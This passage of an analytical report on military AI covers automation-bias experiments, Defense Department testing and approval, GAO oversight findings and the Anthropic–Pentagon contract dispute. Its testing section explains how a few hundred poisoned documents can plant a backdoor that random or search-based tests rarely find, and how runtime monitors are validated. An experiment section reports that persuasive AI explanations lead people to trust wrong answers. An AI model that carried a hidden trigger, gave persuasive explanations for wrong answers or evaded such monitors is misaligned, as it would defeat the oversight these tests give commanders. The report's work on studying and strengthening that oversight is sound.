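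| AI alone | AI and person | Corrections needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% | 12% |
| 80% | 82% | 20% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 94.35% | Impossible |

The same reviewer can improve a weak AI's results and worsen a strong one's, because the strong AI makes fewer errors to correct and gives more right answers that the reviewer might reject. If an AI is 99% accurate, even a reviewer who catches every error will lower overall accuracy by rejecting more than about 1% of the right answers.

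However, accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, even though commanders consider some worse than others. If the 30 corrected errors would have been attacks on friendly aircraft and the 45 new ones only caused delays, the human check would be worth keeping.

### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults from each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a 7- or 10-second limit, in which parts of the aircraft were hard or impossible to see.

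After answering, participants usually received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

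The evidence for the fall is weaker than these figures suggest, because they come from a fitted curve:

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

Here *x* is the person's background score. The curve gives 16% at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where it gives about 19%. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the upper part of the curve is based on few people. However, the raw averages also fell at higher scores.

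Because changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right, Horowitz and Kahn also looked at changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This is better evidence that experience helps people use advice well.

### The West Point experiment

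In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who volunteered through a compulsory course for a little extra credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The team measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a visual guide.

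| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice when they received it (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because the second includes rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake, so its figures are about half as large. The adjustment accounts for differences in AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. The margins of error are about 4 points for the cadets and 3 for the civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

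The figures do not support Kahn and colleagues' interpretation of the bottom row as equal algorithm aversion in both groups, or their conclusion that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The cadets had 516 rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The team counted 229 of these, or 89%, as rejections. But cadets who got 77% right in practice would already have agreed with most of the correct advice, so the count probably includes many who kept a right answer. It therefore does not measure under-reliance.

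The claim that the cadets were better calibrated rests partly on how they responded to the adviser's description. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. Civilians changed theirs 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but it could not improve the cadets' answers in this experiment because the advisers described as tested were wrong as often as the others.

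Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task could also explain it. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice questions are a crude measure of skill.

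The cadets' AI background had no significant effect in the adjusted analysis, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected them. Their average background score was 0.41, almost exactly at the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve, although the two teams calculated the score slightly differently.

The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. A stronger experiment would assign cadets at random to receive AI training or not, then test both groups.

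### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

AI systems increasingly explain their recommendations, which ought to help people spot mistakes. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested what happens when the explanations are misleading. They recruited 205 people from a US university and an online work platform and showed them 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers varied their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

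In about 65% of cases, people based their trust mainly on the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling the two apart, with average ratings of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-equal scores somewhat overstate the problem, because the first comparison left out people who gave prior knowledge as their reason, as those who recognised a wrong answer often would have. Across all cases, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without them.

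The subject and the difficulty made a large difference.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

On difficult questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The most persuasive explanations combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone, much like a professional intelligence briefing. An explanation may therefore do little to protect an officer who cannot check the facts independently.

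### What helps people catch errors

Training probably helps most when it includes cases where the machine is wrong. Before 2003, according to Hawley, Patriot crews mainly practised fixed drills, and passing them counted as being ready for combat. The Army later added situations like the two shootings and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley recommends longer training on difficult cases, but gives no error rates from before and after the changes.

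Telling people how reliable an adviser is can change their behaviour, as it did with the cadets. In the nine-country experiment, however, describing extensive testing made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice, and it made little difference to those who distrusted AI in general. Statements about reliability also have to be accurate, and the confidence scores of the Air Force's missile-recognition model were not.

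People who decide before seeing the advice have an independent answer to compare with it. Everyone in both aircraft experiments did this, so neither experiment can show whether it reduces errors. Fan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that making people think before they accept advice can reduce over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently. A second check adds much less when it starts from the first result, as wrongful arrests after a face match have shown.

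More time should make checking AI advice easier, but the evidence is indirect. In the harder rounds of the nine-country experiment, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. They had less time in some of those rounds, but could also see less of the aircraft, so either could be the cause.

Taking extra time can also make air defence less effective. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, and Hawley writes that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

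### From a survey to combat

Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the public by arguing that junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect civilians to do it differently. The West Point result weakens that argument, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. Serving officers might also differ from cadets, and Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants and mid-career officers.

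The experiments may also understate automation bias in the field, because the advice was wrong about half the time and an army would normally use a much more accurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Long periods without a mistake also make it hard to stay alert, and one general described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

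Both aircraft experiments measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gives no warning. The reported over-reliance on Maven in 2026 involved both kinds of error, since staff acted on a recommendation based on outdated data and some had expected the software to flag such data.

Participants also worked alone and had no orders about when to trust the AI. The Patriot crews did what the Army had trained them to do, so choosing less trusting operators might not have prevented the shootings. Kahn and colleagues agree that procedures can cause over-reliance even when individual operators are not prone to it, and propose experiments with whole teams.

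Nobody in the experiments faced any danger either. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or it might lead them to reject correct information, as the Vincennes crew did.

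## How the US Defense Department tests and approves AI

Testing is the main safeguard against fielding a system with an inherited flaw. In its February 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, explains how testers should examine an AI system while its developers can still change it. Programmes do not have to follow this advice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Department's testing policies are binding but its guidance is generally optional.

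The tests can find many faults, but they are much weaker at showing that a fault is rare, and they cannot rule out a fault that an enemy is looking for. The Department has also been reducing test oversight while trying to adopt AI faster.

### From the dataset to the field

The Department of Defense evaluates datasets through verification and validation. Verification checks whether the data are correctly labelled, plentiful enough, and free from poisoning and unwanted bias, while validation checks whether they suit the mission. Accurately labelled photographs of tanks in a desert would pass verification but fail validation if the army meant to use the model in snow.

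Developers should supply a data card, which records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, how the developers altered them, and their known limits. This helps testers find obvious gaps. Bias against a group is harder to detect when the data do not identify its members, because testers cannot compare the group's error rate with others. Poisoning is also hard to detect, because a few hundred documents among millions can plant a backdoor. Testers also lack good measures of how closely a dataset matches the conditions of use, so at this stage they rely mostly on expert judgement.

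Next, testers score the trained model on data held back from training. Before they do, they need to check that the developers are measuring the right thing. The Department gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose contract rewards only successful detections. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the finished detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable.

To find the model's worst case, testers use search programs that move towards failures by using each result to choose the next input. These programs need a simulator that officials have approved for the purpose. For some models, mathematical methods can also set an upper limit on the error. A search may well find that a model is vulnerable to altered images, but it is unlikely to find a backdoor's secret trigger.

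In system tests, engineers add the model to the larger system step by step, because components that work separately can interact in unexpected ways. Sometimes government testers cannot query the model by itself and must test the whole system from the outside, which makes it harder to tell whether the model, a sensor or the connection between them caused a failure.

Tests with operators should use typical service members rather than engineers or a hand-picked crew. Testers check whether operators rely on the system only as much as its performance justifies, including when the workload suddenly rises, and whether they know what it cannot do. Such a test might have revealed, before the Minab strike, that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated records. A short trial is less likely to reveal how people behave after months without a machine error.

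The Department recommends releasing a system in phases and deciding beforehand how far its performance may fall before somebody intervenes. Monitoring can detect gradual decline as conditions change, but only if somebody checks which of the system's answers were right. Checking is easy for a model that predicts engine failures and much harder for one that identifies targets, because people may never inspect the site of a strike.

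### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system with a failure rate of *p* would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

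Rounded up, the formula gives 299 trials for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A useful approximation is three divided by the failure rate. If testers allow some failures, they need more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 trials | 46 trials | 61 trials |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

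Testers must choose the permitted number of failures in advance, because adding trials until the result looks acceptable gives a bad system several chances to pass. A good system can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

The trials must also be independent. Successive frames of a video show nearly the same scene, so 299 frames from ten flights may provide little more evidence than ten trials. Ten trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

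The same arithmetic applies to runtime assurance, a design the Department of Defense describes as a way to make up for an unpredictable model. A monitor tracks the model and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when the original appears untrustworthy. To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of the model's failures, testers need to see it catch 29 in a row. If the model fails in 1% of cases, they would need about 2,900 trials to see 29 failures, unless they can provoke failures deliberately.

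### Untested conditions and deliberate attacks

A failure rate measured in tests applies only to the mix of conditions in those tests. If 5% of 299 trials take place in snow, that is about 15 trials. Even if the system passes all 15, they cannot rule out a failure rate in snow of up to 18%.

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 0.1% in clear weather and 15% in snow. If it snows on 5% of missions, the overall rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.8%, which meets a 1% limit. In a winter campaign with snow on 60% of missions, the same system would fail about 9% of the time.

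Testing every condition separately is expensive. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, which would need 7,176 trials to show a failure rate below 1% in each. Simulation can run that many trials cheaply, but the results apply in the field only if the simulator reproduces whatever the model responds to.

Each retrained version also needs new trials. If developers released a new model every 90 days, as those working with the 18th Airborne Corps did, testers would need to run 33 trials a day to show that each version's failure rate was below 0.1%.

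No number of random trials gives assurance against an adversary who chooses the worst case. Suppose one input in a million fools a model. In 2,995 random trials, testers would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. An adversary who finds one can use it in every encounter, and the model will fail each time. Testers can search for such inputs as an adversary would, but an unsuccessful search shows only that they found none with the time and methods they had.

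### Reviews of autonomous weapons

The Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, adds two reviews for autonomous weapons. According to the Department of Defense, a panel conducts the first before formal development begins. The panel checks that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will stop or seek new orders if it cannot finish an attack in the time the commander intended. It also examines the plans for realistic tests, including tests against an adversary.

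The second review comes before the weapon enters service. Reviewers check that the testing was adequate and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. These reviews are separate from any review of the weapon's legality under international law.

The guidebook's account of the directive gives no maximum failure rate. Testing has to be sufficient for the possible consequences of an unintended attack, so officials must decide whether 299 successful trials are enough or 2,995 are needed. This flexibility is sensible, because a weapon that attacks incoming missiles over open sea poses less risk to civilians than one used in a town. But it also means that the strictness of a review depends on the people who conduct it.

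The directive's reviews would not normally cover decision-support software such as Maven, because a person approves each target. The directive's scope is also disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) argued that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### GAO's review of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of "responsible AI", the Department's approach to making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, officials said in February that the Department had reported 378 uses of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* adds that the officials thought the true number was probably higher. Most federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses, but the Department is exempt.

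The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance on responsible AI, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. In August 2025 the Department placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Before that, its chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

The system depends on the services and agencies sharing what they learn, but their working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four services or agencies told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while it set up its own oversight.

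The office responsible for the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and CDAO officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that the Department could not fully identify which of its staff worked on AI or which posts needed AI skills.

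GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes reported the results.

| Answer about the selected project | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| An oversight body exists or is being set up | 9 |
| Outputs will be monitored continuously after deployment | 7 |
| The office has identified operational risks | 6 |
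| No requirement matches the responsible AI principles | 4 |

Oversight bodies were more common than the work they are meant to oversee. Four offices had not identified operational risks, and without a list of risks, testers have little basis for choosing which conditions to sample. Respondents from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs.

GAO warns against generalising from the ten projects to all 378. The offices reported on their own practices, and because they answered in the summer of 2025, their answers mostly describe practice before the Department's new AI strategy of January 2026. Some comments described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said it had no responsible AI tools that worked on classified networks, and the Air Force said suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

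GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets, and that the Department deal with the staff shortage. The Department agreed to both. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which were still open in May 2026.

### Weapons testing and AI purchases

GAO advises weapons programmes to involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes, give testers access to digital models of the weapon and keep asking users for their views. It found that the Department's binding rules for software and urgent purchases contained some of this advice, but that the rules covering most weapons spending largely left it out. The Department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

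Involving testers early matters more for machine learning than for most equipment, because a gap in the training data is easier to fill before training. If testers first see a system when it is nearly complete and find that it fails in snow, fixing it may require building a new dataset and repeating every test that followed training.

Contracts can also determine what testers can examine. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, including four purchases by the Department of Defense. None of the agencies systematically recorded lessons from these purchases, such as which contract terms had secured rights to data or required adequate testing. If one programme discovered too late that it had no right to see a supplier's training data, the next could therefore repeat the mistake. The Department agreed to start collecting such lessons.

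Independent oversight of testing has shrunk. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. In November, he ordered the Department to reduce test oversight and simplify test requirements.

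The law still requires this office to approve the operational test plans of major weapons programmes, as GAO explained in December 2025. The office can therefore still reject a bad plan, but a smaller staff will probably have less time to find its flaws. Smaller AI projects may lose more oversight, because the requirement applies only to major programmes.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Defense Department has serious reasons to field AI quickly. GAO found in June 2025 that the expected time for 79 major weapons programmes to deliver their first working capability averaged about 12 years. A model designed today would be obsolete long before then, and rival states are investing heavily in military AI. Delay can also lead to deaths if the system being held back works better than the one in use.

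In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth called for a "wartime footing" and an "AI first" force. He set new timelines for development and told the Department to measure how much new AI helps its missions. In June, President Trump also directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

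The Department can test AI systems thoroughly and still adopt them quickly, up to a point. In its 2022 plan, it presented responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, on the grounds that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. Automated tests can run thousands of trials overnight, and releasing a system to a few users first can reveal problems sooner than a long review on paper. But some evidence takes time to collect. Testers who need to know how a model performs in snow, for example, have to wait for winter or rely on a simulator.

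The strategy also changed what the Department means by responsible AI. Under the 2022 plan, the term mainly concerned how the Department designs, tests and uses a system. According to GAO, it now includes using models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. A contract without such restrictions gives commanders more freedom but does not show that the model works.

The strategy makes "objectivity" a main criterion for buying models. Civilian agencies already had a related rule. Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", but left room for exceptions for national security systems.

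Objectivity is a reasonable criterion for models that summarise intelligence or suggest how to respond to a crisis, since tests have found that some models' advice changes with the countries named in the prompt. But it is difficult to measure, because somebody has to decide which differences are justified, and officials may be slow to notice bias towards their own government's views. The criterion is also of little use for image recognition, where the main danger is that a model fails in some places or weather conditions.

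### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over who decides whether a model is reliable enough for weapons went to court in 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth ordered the Department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

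Anthropic holds that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The company knows more than its customers about how it trained Claude and where the model fails. GAO's findings lend Anthropic's view some support, because a Department with unfilled oversight posts and little information from suppliers may struggle to judge a model by itself.

The Department holds that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to permit. Its officials answer to elected leaders, and they know the missions and the classified conditions in which a weapon would operate. Commanders also have reason to worry about depending on software whose maker can forbid a use they consider essential. Even if a contract allows "any lawful use" of a supplier's software, a weapon that relies on it would still have to pass the reviews under Directive 3000.09.

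Both approaches have disadvantages. Anthropic's ban would forbid even a weapon that passed both reviews. The Department's approach makes its own reviews the only check, at a time when it is reducing test oversight. Neither side has published a failure rate for Claude in an autonomous weapon. A contract could instead require a stated number of successful trials in each condition the weapon is intended for and let both the company and the Department see the results, although they would still have to agree on an acceptable failure rate.

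The courts have considered the government's power to punish or exclude a supplier, not Claude's reliability. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on its designation as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, but not to order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or to bar military contractors from unrelated business with it.

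A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September in a parallel case under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk that the law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

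The September ruling therefore remained in force in late November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.
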